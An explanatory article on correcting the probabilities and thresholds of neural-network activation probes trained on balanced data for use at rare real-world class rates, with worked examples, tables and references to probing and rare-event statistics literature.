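# Calibrating probes trained on balanced data when the real class rates differ

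## What is a probe, and why is its training data balanced?

A probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of an input, such as whether a statement is true or a message is toxic. Researchers usually train probes on equal numbers of cases with and without the property, though in ordinary use the property may occur in one case in a hundred or a thousand. The probe's output looks like a probability, but it is at best correct for a population in which half the cases have the property. Calibrating a probe means making its probabilities match the frequencies in the population where people use it.

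Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each of its layers computes a list of activations for every token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) probed Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for toxicity and truthfulness. Each list in that model has 2,304 entries.

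Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because a probe has its own trainable parameters and takes a reading without changing the model. They attached probes at different depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they probed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that high probe accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the property being probed, but doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

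Probes are now also used as monitors. Checking every user request with a language model is expensive, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that outperform language models at this job at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. To decide whether to block a request, an operator needs to know what a particular score means, not just how well the probe separates the two classes, which is enough for comparing layers.

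### From activations to a probability

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the intercept:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the intercept. The sigmoid function then squeezes the raw score s into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2.2 becomes 0.9, and a score of −2.2 becomes 0.1.

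To train the probe, a researcher supplies positives (cases that have the property) and negatives (cases that lack it). An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) defines as a loss that is lowest when the predictions equal the true class probabilities. So an output of 0.9 is meant to indicate that 90% of cases with similar activations are positive, assuming the cases come from a population like the training data.

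Some researchers compute w without an optimiser. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, subtract the negatives' average activations from the positives' and use the difference as w. The output of this difference-in-means probe can also go through a sigmoid, but the method doesn't ensure that the result is a trustworthy probability.

### The vocabulary, on one set of counts

Suppose a probe screens 1,000 emails for spam, and 200 of them are spam. The class rate, meaning the share of positives in a population, is 20%. Statisticians also call it the prior, the base rate or the prevalence. The odds of spam are 200 to 800, or 0.25, and the natural logarithm of the odds, called the logit, is −1.39. The sigmoid turns a logit back into a probability. A linear probe's raw score is a logit, so the sigmoid turns it into the probe's predicted probability.

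The threshold is the score at which the probe starts to flag. At a threshold of 0.5, say, the counts come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not spam | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of positives that the probe flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 160 of 240, or 67%. Of the three, only precision depends on the ratio of positives to negatives, because it is calculated from flagged cases in both classes.

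AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how often a spam email scores higher than a legitimate one. Pairing every spam email with every legitimate one makes 160,000 pairs, and if the spam email has the higher score in 144,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Random scores give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and neither the threshold nor the class rate affects it.

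A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of 50 emails that score 0.8, 40 should be spam. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the probabilities are from the frequencies. It groups cases into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. If half the emails are in a bin with a gap of 0.1 and the other half are in a bin with no gap, the ECE is 0.05. A probe can have a high AUROC and poor calibration, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

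The likelihood ratio expresses how many times more probable an observation is among positives than among negatives. A flag has probability 80% for spam and 10% for other mail, so its likelihood ratio is 8. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, combines this with the class rate:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For the spam probe, multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives odds of 2. A flagged email is twice as likely to be spam as not, which agrees with the 160 and 80 in the table. The prior odds are the odds of spam before looking at the email, and the likelihood ratio is how much the probe's flag changes them.

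### Why researchers balance

Balanced classes make accuracy easy to interpret. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. A common comparison is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always answering with the more common class. This baseline is 50% when the classes are equal in size, but it can be much higher when they are not. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of tool-calling language models, it was 99.92% for one model. *PRISM* therefore reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each class. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on that measure, and the probe scored 96.91%.

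Class imbalance can also cause problems in fitting, because cross-entropy adds up over the training cases. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, the negatives can dominate the total. A probe that outputs 0.01 for everything has a low loss but, at a threshold of 0.5, never flags anything. Palit and colleagues used 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives per concept to keep class imbalance from biasing either the probe's direction or its measured accuracy. This reason is weaker for the direction, because they used difference-in-means probes, which average each class separately. Unequal class sizes make the smaller class's mean noisier but don't bias it.

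The third reason is to control what the probe learns. If positives and negatives differ in some irrelevant way, the probe may pick up that difference, so the standard remedy is to match the classes on it. Matching each positive with a negative also makes the classes equal in size.

Topic is the obvious thing to match. Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, built probes to spot urgent queries from cancer patients, and noticed that queries about liver metastases separate trivially from queries about parking. A probe could grade urgency by topic alone. They therefore paired ordinary queries with more urgent ones on the same topic. For a further scale, the sensitivity of the subject matter, they had no such pairs, and topic explained 81% of the variance in the probe's scores, against 12% and 22% on the two urgency scales. (Some of that gap is inevitable, since sensitivity is partly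 a matter of topic.)

Polarity, meaning whether a sentence affirms or denies something, is a subtler case. Marks and Tegmark paired a set of statements placing cities in countries with a second set that inserts the word "not". The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model assigns to it was 0.85 in the affirmative set and −0.63 in the negated set. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can therefore appear to detect truth when it has only learned which names belong together. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found this pattern in two base models (models not trained as assistants), where probes trained on simple affirmative statements ranked false negated statements above true ones. After the models underwent supervised fine-tuning, probes trained the same way ranked the negated statements correctly.

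Length can also mislead a probe, and balancing the classes by length and count can leave other confounds in place. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes to tell test questions from ordinary user prompts. The test questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user prompts 113, so she sampled user prompts to reproduce the length distribution of the test questions, with 1,076 of each. She had not matched the classes on layout, and when she rewrote user prompts in the layout of a benchmark, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. The figure fell to 7.2% once both layouts appeared in both classes of the training data.

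### Three ways to balance

The simplest way to balance a dataset of 100 positives and 900 negatives is to discard 800 negatives at random. This loses data, which matters a good deal unless there are millions of negatives.

Another method is to repeat each positive nine times, which keeps every negative but adds no new information. Some researchers generate new positives instead. Řeháček and colleagues had little choice, because their real search logs contained only 28 queries at the top grade of medical urgency and 2 at the top grade of psychological urgency, and they reserved all of these for evaluation. They used a language model to write the top-grade training examples.

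The remaining method keeps the data unchanged and weights the loss, so that an error on a positive counts nine times as much as an error on a negative. Common software has a single setting for this. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used it to train spam probes on a few positives and 1,750 negatives. With 10 positives, each one counts as much as 175 negatives. They found that weighting the loss worked better than weighted sampling, which draws the rare class more often.

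Weighting is easy to overlook because the training file keeps its original proportions, but the fitted probabilities come out as if half the training examples were positive. The training rate, meaning the class rate built into the fit, is 50% under all three methods. The deployment rate is the class rate among the cases the probe is used on.

### A current example

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) follow what is now fairly standard practice. They gave two open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the same questions under two instructions, one to reason step by step and one to answer immediately. They saved the activations at every token of the written reasoning. They then patched these states, one at a time, into the direct-answer run, replacing the activations at the last position of the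 prompt, and let the model continue. They labeled a saved state positive if the resulting answer was correct and negative otherwise.

Across 25 tasks and 9,120 questions, this gave 1.77 million labelled states per layer for Llama and 2.24 million for Qwen. Most patches failed, so on average only 17% of the Llama states and 28% of the Qwen states were positive. The share varied widely between tasks. For Llama, it ranged from 4% on a task about geometric shapes to 47% on Boolean expressions.

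The authors fitted a separate logistic-regression probe for each task and layer. For training, they discarded negatives until the two classes were equal. For evaluation, they kept every state from questions the probe had not trained on, leaving the classes at their natural rates. The AUROC averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. AUROC is a sound measure for testing whether the two kinds of state differ, which was their purpose, and balancing the training data does not undermine their conclusion.

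Their formula, however, describes the probe's output as the probability that patching a state recovers the answer. After training on balanced data, the output equals that probability only when half of all patches succeed. On the geometric shapes task, the Llama probe has an AUROC of 0.91 and the true class rate is 4%, but we can't tell from either figure what share of the states scoring 0.9 would recover the answer.

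### Label shift

The difference between a balanced training set and the real population is an instance of label shift, also called prior shift, in which the class rate changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Heiser and colleagues give sampling by class as an example. Discarding negatives at random fits the definition exactly, but using hand-matched negatives or machine-written positives may not, since these can also change the distribution of inputs within a class.

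A different problem, covariate shift, occurs when the mix of inputs changes but the probability of the property given the input stays the same. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, cites a rule of thumb that label shift is the better assumption when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift is better when the features cause the class.

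Under label shift, the prior odds change between training and deployment, but the likelihood ratio of a given observation stays the same. A score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one. Balanced training data has prior odds of one to one, so the likelihood ratio behind that score is nine. In a population with one positive for every 999 negatives, the same likelihood ratio gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.009.

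## How does balanced training change the probabilities a probe reports?

On the logit scale, label shift moves every probability by the same constant. The derivation needs only Bayes' rule. Take a case with activations h. In the training population, the odds that it is positive are

training odds = [training rate / (1 − training rate)] × likelihood ratio of h

and in deployment they are

deployment odds = [deployment rate / (1 − deployment rate)] × likelihood ratio of h

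The likelihood ratio is the same in both lines, so dividing the second by the first removes it, and taking logarithms leaves

deployment logit = training logit + logit(deployment rate) − logit(training rate)

With balanced training, the last term is zero because the odds at 50% are 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The correct logit is then the reported logit plus the logit of the deployment rate, which is −2.20 at a rate of 10%, −4.60 at 1% and −6.91 at 0.1%.

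*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives the same rule without logits, for any number of classes. The rule multiplies each class's probability by its deployment rate divided by its training rate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a reported probability of 0.9 and a deployment rate of 1%, the positive class gets 0.9 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.018 and the negative class gets 0.1 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.198. After rescaling, the probability of the positive class is 0.018/0.216, or 8.3%.

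This is what the outputs of a balanced probe mean at three deployment rates, if the probe is calibrated on balanced data:

| Reported probability | True probability at a 10% rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

When only 1% of real cases are positive, a case that scores 0.99 has a 50% chance of being positive. The absolute error is largest at a reported 0.91, where a reader would feel fairly sure but the true probability is 0.09. The relative error is largest at low scores, which the probe overstates almost a hundredfold, but few people will mind whether a probability is 0.1% or 10% if they would ignore the case either way. The order of the cases doesn't change, so AUROC doesn't reflect these errors.

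The error runs the other way when positives are common. If 95% of cases are positive, a reported 0.5 means 95%.

### The case-control result

The derivation is about true probabilities, but a probe is a fitted model, and it isn't obvious that fitting it to an artificially balanced sample gives the same weights as fitting it to the population. Epidemiologists faced this problem long before probes existed. To study a rare disease, they recruit similar numbers of patients (cases) and healthy people (controls), because a random sample of the population would contain hardly any patients.

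Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that ordinary logistic regression gives correct odds ratios and standard errors on case-control data, even though it ignores that the sampling depended on the disease. For a probe, this means that the weights w are correct and only the intercept b is wrong.

A derivation in *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2014) shows how discarding negatives shifts the log-odds. Suppose a researcher keeps every positive and one in 99 negatives. For any given activations, the odds of being positive are multiplied by 99, so the log-odds rise by ln 99, or 4.60. If the log-odds were a linear function of the activations before, they still are, with the same slopes and a higher intercept. Logistic regression on the subsample therefore estimates the right slopes, and subtracting 4.60 from the intercept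 recovers the original function.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, brought the method to political science, where the rare event was war. Their dataset had 303,814 entries, each a pair of countries in a given year, and only 1,042 of the pairs were at war. Collecting good variables for 300,000 peaceful pairs is a waste of effort, so they recommend keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the rest. Their correction subtracts the following from the fitted intercept:

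ln[ (1 − τ)/τ × ȳ/(1 − ȳ) ]

Here τ is the share of positives in the population and ȳ is the share in the sample. With equal numbers of wars and non-wars in the sample, the same logit shift would subtract 5.67 from the fitted log-odds, so a fitted probability of 0.9 would correspond to a 3% chance of war.

A case-control sample alone does not identify τ, the share of cases in the population (*Deep non-parametric logistic model with case-control data and external summary information*, 2024). The researcher fixed the share of cases in the sample by design, so τ has to come from another source.

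### When the slopes move too

The guarantee about slopes holds when the model is correctly specified, meaning that the true log-odds are linear in the features. Fithian and Hastie use an invented example about oatmeal and a rare disease to show how badly it can fail otherwise. Half the population eats oatmeal, and 10% have a family history of the disease. Oatmeal raises the log-odds of disease from −4 to −1 among people with a family history and lowers them from −5 to −10 among everyone else. A model with one coefficient for oatmeal and one for family history can't represent both effects, so its oatmeal coefficient is a compromise between them.

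On the full population, the oatmeal coefficient is 1.4, so oatmeal looks harmful. On a balanced sample it is −0.83, so oatmeal looks protective, and adjusting the intercept cannot correct the sign. Logistic regression fits probabilities rather than logits, so differences in logit have little effect on the fit where the probability is close to zero. In the full population, people without a family history are in such a region. Balancing raises all the log-odds by the same amount, which moves this much larger group's probabilities away from zero and gives the group more influence on the fit.

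Linear probes are surely misspecified to some degree. Fithian and Hastie point out that 1,000 features have 500,500 quadratic terms, and a linear probe leaves out all of them. A probe trained on balanced data may therefore differ in direction as well as intercept from one trained at the natural rate. The oatmeal case is deliberately extreme, though, and is a poor guide to how large the difference is for real activations.

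The logit shift also works when the linear model is misspecified, as long as the probe is calibrated on balanced data. This is because Bayes' rule applies to the probe's score just as it applies to the full list of activations. If 90% of the cases scoring 0.9 are positive in a balanced population, then 8.3% of cases with that score are positive when the positive rate is 1%, even if another linear probe would have separated the classes better. Misspecification affects the probabilities mainly because it can spoil the probe's calibration on balanced data.

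A related difficulty is that most probes are trained with an L2 penalty, a term in the loss that grows with the squared weights and pulls them towards zero. The penalty shrinks the weights more when the data contain less information about them. King and Zeng show that a case contributes information about the weights in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. So with the same number of cases and the same penalty, a probe trained at a 1% rate will usually have smaller weights than one trained on balanced data, and shifting the intercept doesn't remove that difference.

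Dropping the penalty is seldom an option, because a probe often has more weights than training cases, and some combination of activations then separates the two classes perfectly. Without a penalty, the weights grow without limit and every training case gets a probability near 0 or 1. The case-control theorem applies to large samples and an unpenalised fit, but people train most probes under very different conditions.

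### Class weights and midpoint cuts

A short calculation confirms that weighting the loss has the same effect as balancing the sample. Consider cases with identical activations, of which a share q are positive. If errors on positives have weight w₁ and errors on negatives weight w₀, the average loss for reporting p is

−w₁ q ln p − w₀ (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest when

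p/(1 − p) = (w₁/w₀) × q/(1 − q)

Weighting the classes multiplies the odds a probe reports by the ratio of the weights. With 1% positives and weights of 99 to 1, the logit rises by ln 99. It rises by the same amount if a researcher discards 98 of every 99 negatives or includes each positive 99 times. Synthetic positives are an exception. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) points out that one popular way of making them also distorts the distribution within the positive class.

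*PROBE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accounts for the shift. It speeds up database queries such as "does this image show this airline's logo?", where asking a language model about every row would cost too much. One query had 5 matches among 230,400 candidates. The system trains a class-weighted, L2-penalised logistic regression on a small model's hidden states, then fits a second model to calibrate the scores before treating them as probabilities. The second model has one slope but separate intercepts for the training sample and the remaining rows, based on the case-control result. Zhao, Fu and colleagues call this an approximation because the system selects likely matches for its training sample instead of drawing at random from each class.

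Difference-of-means probes have no loss to weight. With them, the assumption of 50% enters when someone puts the cut-off halfway between the two class means. King and Zeng give the best cut-off for two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means μ₀ and μ₁:

(μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + ln[(1 − τ)/τ] / (μ₁ − μ₀)

The first part is the midpoint, and the second part is zero only when τ is 50%. At a 1% rate, with means three standard deviations apart, the cut-off should be 1.53 standard deviations above the midpoint, slightly beyond the average positive.

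### A running example

An idealised probe makes it possible to put numbers on all this without any of the complications above. Suppose its raw scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 3, around a mean of +4.5 for positives and −4.5 for negatives. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a score s is then

[(s + 4.5)² − (s − 4.5)²] / (2 × 3²) = 18s/18 = s

The raw score is exactly the log-likelihood ratio, as it is whenever the two class means are plus and minus half the variance. The probe is therefore perfectly calibrated when half the cases are positive. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's has mean 9 and standard deviation 4.24, which gives an AUROC of 0.983, excellent by most standards.

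Its average output is 0.901 for positives and 0.099 for negatives. The typical negative scores far lower than that, around 0.011, but about 7% of negatives score above 0.5 and they pull up the average. Mixing the two classes at different rates gives the following:

| Deployment rate | Average reported probability | Ratio to the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.179 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.107 | 10.7 |
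| 0.1% | 0.099 | 99 |

When 1% of examples are positive, the probe's average output is nearly eleven times the true rate. The average barely changes when the true rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, because negative examples contribute nearly all of it at these rates. Subtracting 4.60 from each logit makes the average at a 1% rate exactly 0.01.

The expected calibration error at a 1% positive rate is only about 0.097, because most cases are negatives that score near zero and have a small absolute error. Among the cases scoring 0.9, which are the ones an operator would look at, the score exceeds the actual positive rate by 0.82.

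### Calibration measured on probes

Researchers who balance their data rarely check how balancing affects the probabilities. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a widely used method for generating synthetic examples of the rare class, states that balanced training makes the probabilities for that class too high. It found no calibration measure in the 71 empirical studies it examined. Two studies of probes did measure calibration, and both found substantial errors. The class rate can't explain the errors in the first study and is unlikely to explain those in the second.

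In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They paired each of 500 questions with its correct answer and one wrong answer. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and internet slang. The probes were L2-penalised logistic regressions on the activations of four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 questions in all four styles.

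Across the 16 combinations of model and style, the expected calibration error averaged 0.341. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores on separate labelled cases, reduced it to 0.135. Since every question contributes one right and one wrong answer, the class rate is 50% in both training and testing. The logit shift is therefore zero, and none of the error comes from a difference in class rates.

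Overconfidence is a better explanation. In one case, the probe for Llama-3-8B gave a wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the correct answer to the same question 0.003. If a probe's outputs were all 0 or 1, its ECE would equal its share of wrong classifications, and some of these probes come close to that. On slang, the probe for Gemma-3-4B had an ECE of 0.395 and misclassified 38.5% of the cases. The training set had 800 examples, while the models have between 2,304 and 4,096 activations per token, so the probes could easily overfit.

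Calibration also depended on writing style. The average ECE was already 0.231 on textbook prose, and it was between 0.356 and 0.400 on the other three styles. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 on textbook prose, 1.00 on clinical shorthand and 0.04 on slang. Changing the style shifted the whole range of scores up or down, much as a change in the class rate shifts the correct logits, even though the class rate stayed at 50% throughout.

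The ECE of 0.135 that remains after Platt scaling may be partly noise. Mishra and colleagues had to split their test questions to fit the curve, which left 100 cases for measuring the ECE in ten bins. With so few cases, even a perfectly calibrated probe would show an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance if its scores were evenly spread. Chance alone doesn't explain the raw errors, which were measured on all 200 test cases and were at least 0.19 for every combination.

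In the other study, the errors were mostly in the opposite direction from those that rare positives produce. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. Their calibration curves, which plot the observed frequency of positives against the reported probability, lay above the diagonal on most of their datasets. The probes therefore underestimated the stakes, at least as judged by GPT-4o, which supplied the labels.

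Label shift would produce underestimation if positives were more common in testing than in training. McKenzie and colleagues subsampled the test sets to be half high-stakes and half low-stakes. The training set contained about 8,000 synthetic messages, which GPT-4o wrote in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. That puts the share of high-stakes messages in training near 50% too, although the researchers then filtered out ambiguous messages and those with giveaway words, which may have removed more of one class than the other.

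An imbalance in the training data would have to be large to matter much. For a probe to report 0.5 where 70% of test cases are positive, the training data would need to be only 30% positive. An imbalance would also shift the logits by the same amount on every dataset, but calibration varied a good deal between datasets and was especially poor on social media posts about mental health. The move from synthetic messages to real ones is a more likely cause of the poor calibration, though filtering may have contributed a little.

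Neither study tested a probe at a class rate far from its training rate, and the errors they found would add to the logit shift. A probe that underestimates probabilities on a balanced test set can still overestimate them when positives are rare. Suppose 70% of the cases a probe scores at 0.5 are positive in a balanced population. In a population with 1% positives, only 2.3% of the cases with that score would be positive, so the probe would overstate the probability about twentyfold. For the medical probes, positives are correct answers, so with a reliable medical assistant the probe would instead underestimate the probability that an answer is correct.

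McKenzie and colleagues knew that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so to send the most uncertain cases to a larger model, they chose those with scores nearest the median instead of nearest 0.5. This is sensible on a balanced test set, because the median falls roughly where the two classes meet. But in the running example at a 1% rate, the median case scores 0.011 and has a true probability of about 1 in 8,600, so this method would send the larger model some of the most obvious negatives. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using it in a deployed system.

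## What happens to thresholds and false alarms when positives are rare?

When positives become rare, a probe's false-positive and true-positive rates at a fixed threshold stay the same, because label shift doesn't change how scores are distributed within either class. Precision falls, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out, because there are more negatives for every positive. When half the examples are positive, there is one negative per positive. When 1% are positive, there are 99, each as likely to cause a false alarm as before.

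In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 is a raw score of 0, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the average positive and 1.5 above the average negative. The probe therefore flags 93.3% of positives and 6.7% of negatives at any class rate. Among 100,000 cases, that gives:

| Deployment rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46,660 | 3,340 | 93.3% | 0.07 |
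| 10% | 9,332 | 6,013 | 60.8% | 0.64 |
| 1% | 933 | 6,614 | 12.4% | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | 93 | 6,674 | 1.4% | 72 |

False alarms only double from the top row to the bottom, while true alarms fall by a factor of 500.

Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms, but the probe then misses more positives. At a 1% rate, a case has a true probability of 0.5 when its raw score is 4.60, which the probe reports as 0.99. A threshold at that score gives a true-positive rate of 48.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.12%. Among 100,000 cases, the probe now raises 487 true alarms and 120 false ones, so precision is 80%. It misses 513 of the 1,000 positives, up from 67. That is 446 fewer true alarms and 6,494 fewer false ones, or about 15 false alarms avoided for each true alarm lost.

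At a 0.1% rate, the same step raises the threshold further, to 6.91. Precision is 75%, but the probe catches only 21% of positives. Moving the threshold doesn't make the probe better at telling the classes apart, so reducing false alarms this way always means missing more positives.

### How low the false-positive rate has to be

With r for the deployment rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, precision is

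precision = r × TPR / [r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR]

Half of all flags are correct when FPR = TPR × r/(1 − r), where r is the rate of the positive class. When positives are rare, most flags can be correct only if the false-positive rate is no higher than roughly r.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. He imagined a small installation that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the class rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of intrusions at that false-positive rate, precision drops only to 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even if the detector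 catches every intrusion.

Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, not by how well it recognises intrusions. He says his rates were assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. He also expected that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate.

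*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives a more recent example of the same pattern, using a hypothetical defence against call impersonation that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate calls. If one call in a thousand is an attack, 8.3% of its interventions are correct. Stopping every attack would raise that figure only to 9.1%, while interrupting a tenth as many legitimate calls would raise it to 47.4%. Ho and colleagues also suggest checking only high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks make up a bigger share of cases, which improves precision without changing the detector.

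### Choosing the threshold from costs

Whether one missed positive is worth 15 false alarms depends on what each of them costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best threshold by comparing expected costs. Suppose that a false alarm costs F, a missed positive costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a case with true probability p, flagging costs (1 − p) × F on average and not flagging costs p × M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

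p > F/(F + M)

With equal costs the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, it is 0.01.

This threshold applies to the true probability. A balanced probe's raw score differs from the true logit by the logit of the deployment rate, so the threshold on the raw score is

ln(F/M) + ln[(1 − r)/r]

The first term depends only on costs and the second only on the class rate. At a 1% rate with equal costs, the result is the 4.60 used above. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm at that rate, the terms cancel and the best threshold is 0, the balanced probe's default, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Keeping this default therefore means treating a miss as 99 times as costly as a false alarm at a 1% rate, or 999 times at a 0.1% rate. That may well be right for a monitor that looks for catastrophic behaviour, but few people who balance their training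 data choose this ratio deliberately.

Conversely, Elkan proves that multiplying the number of negatives in training by p*/(1 − p*) makes a classifier's 0.5 threshold equivalent to some other threshold p*. Keeping one negative in 99 corresponds to p* = 0.01, which matches the cost ratio just described.

Correcting only for the class rate can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose that a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and the class rate is 1%. The best threshold on the raw score is then 1.60, where the running example catches 83% of positives with a precision of 29%. If each miss counts as 20 false alarms, the total per 100,000 cases is about 5,400 at this threshold, 7,950 at the default threshold, and 10,400 at 4.60. An operator who subtracts 4.60 from the logits and flags everything above 0.5 is using the last of these thresholds. The subtraction gives the right probabilities, but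 0.5 is too high a threshold when misses are so much worse than false alarms.

Correct decisions can have costs too. If a person reviews every flagged case, true alarms take time as well as false ones. In the general formula, F is the cost of flagging a negative minus the cost of leaving it alone, and M is the cost of leaving a positive alone minus the cost of flagging it. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure these costs from different baselines. In a well-known credit dataset, refusing a bad customer costs 0 and refusing a good one costs 1, although the bank's cashflow is the same in both cases.

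The costs may also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, those thresholds correspond to probabilities of 0.995 and 0.975 reported by a probe trained on balanced data.

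All of this assumes that the probe's corrected probabilities are right, at least near the threshold. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that for a single fixed threshold, calibration elsewhere doesn't matter as long as each case falls on the correct side. A hospital that knows its costs and its class rate can therefore use a probe that confuses 0.6 and 0.8, if both are on the same side of its threshold. If the class rate is uncertain, the best threshold is too, and the probe has to be calibrated over the whole range where that threshold might lie.

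It is also possible to pick the threshold by measuring errors on labelled cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes choosing it to minimise a weighted combination of the false-positive and false-negative rates, with false alarms on harmless traffic weighted most heavily. The average cost per case is

(1 − r) × F × FPR + r × M × (1 − TPR)

so each weight amounts to a cost multiplied by the share of cases in that class. When harmful requests are rare, a heavy weight on false alarms makes sense even if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

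### Recovering deployment precision from a balanced test

A balanced test set is enough to predict precision at any other class rate, provided that only the class rate differs. The true-positive and false-positive rates carry over, so they can go straight into the formula for precision. If a paper reports only its precision on a balanced test, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

deployment odds = [r/(1 − r)] × [balanced precision/(1 − balanced precision)]

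The running example has a balanced precision of 93.3%, or odds of 14 to 1. At a 1% positive rate, the odds are 14/99, or 0.141, which gives a precision of 12.4%, as in the table. If the test set isn't balanced, the calculation also requires dividing by the odds of a positive in the test set.

*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends testing on data with the real class rate where possible, but describes this as impractical in many cases. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the test set would need about 10,000 labelled negatives for every positive. The paper's alternative is to adjust the precision for the class rate and plot it against that rate, preferably on a logarithmic scale. This plot is also a sensible way to present a probe's precision when the class rate in deployment is unknown.

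*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) checks the formula on a detector applied to three pools of data in which positives made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of cases. Precision averaged 0.955 on the first two pools but was only 0.183 on the third, so it can't be treated as a fixed property of the detector. The formula gives 0.177 for the third pool. This isn't a pure forecast, because it uses that pool's own true-positive rate. The first pool doesn't test the formula, since every flag is correct when there are no negatives. Still, the formula accounts for the fall in precision with a single false-positive rate of 0.361.

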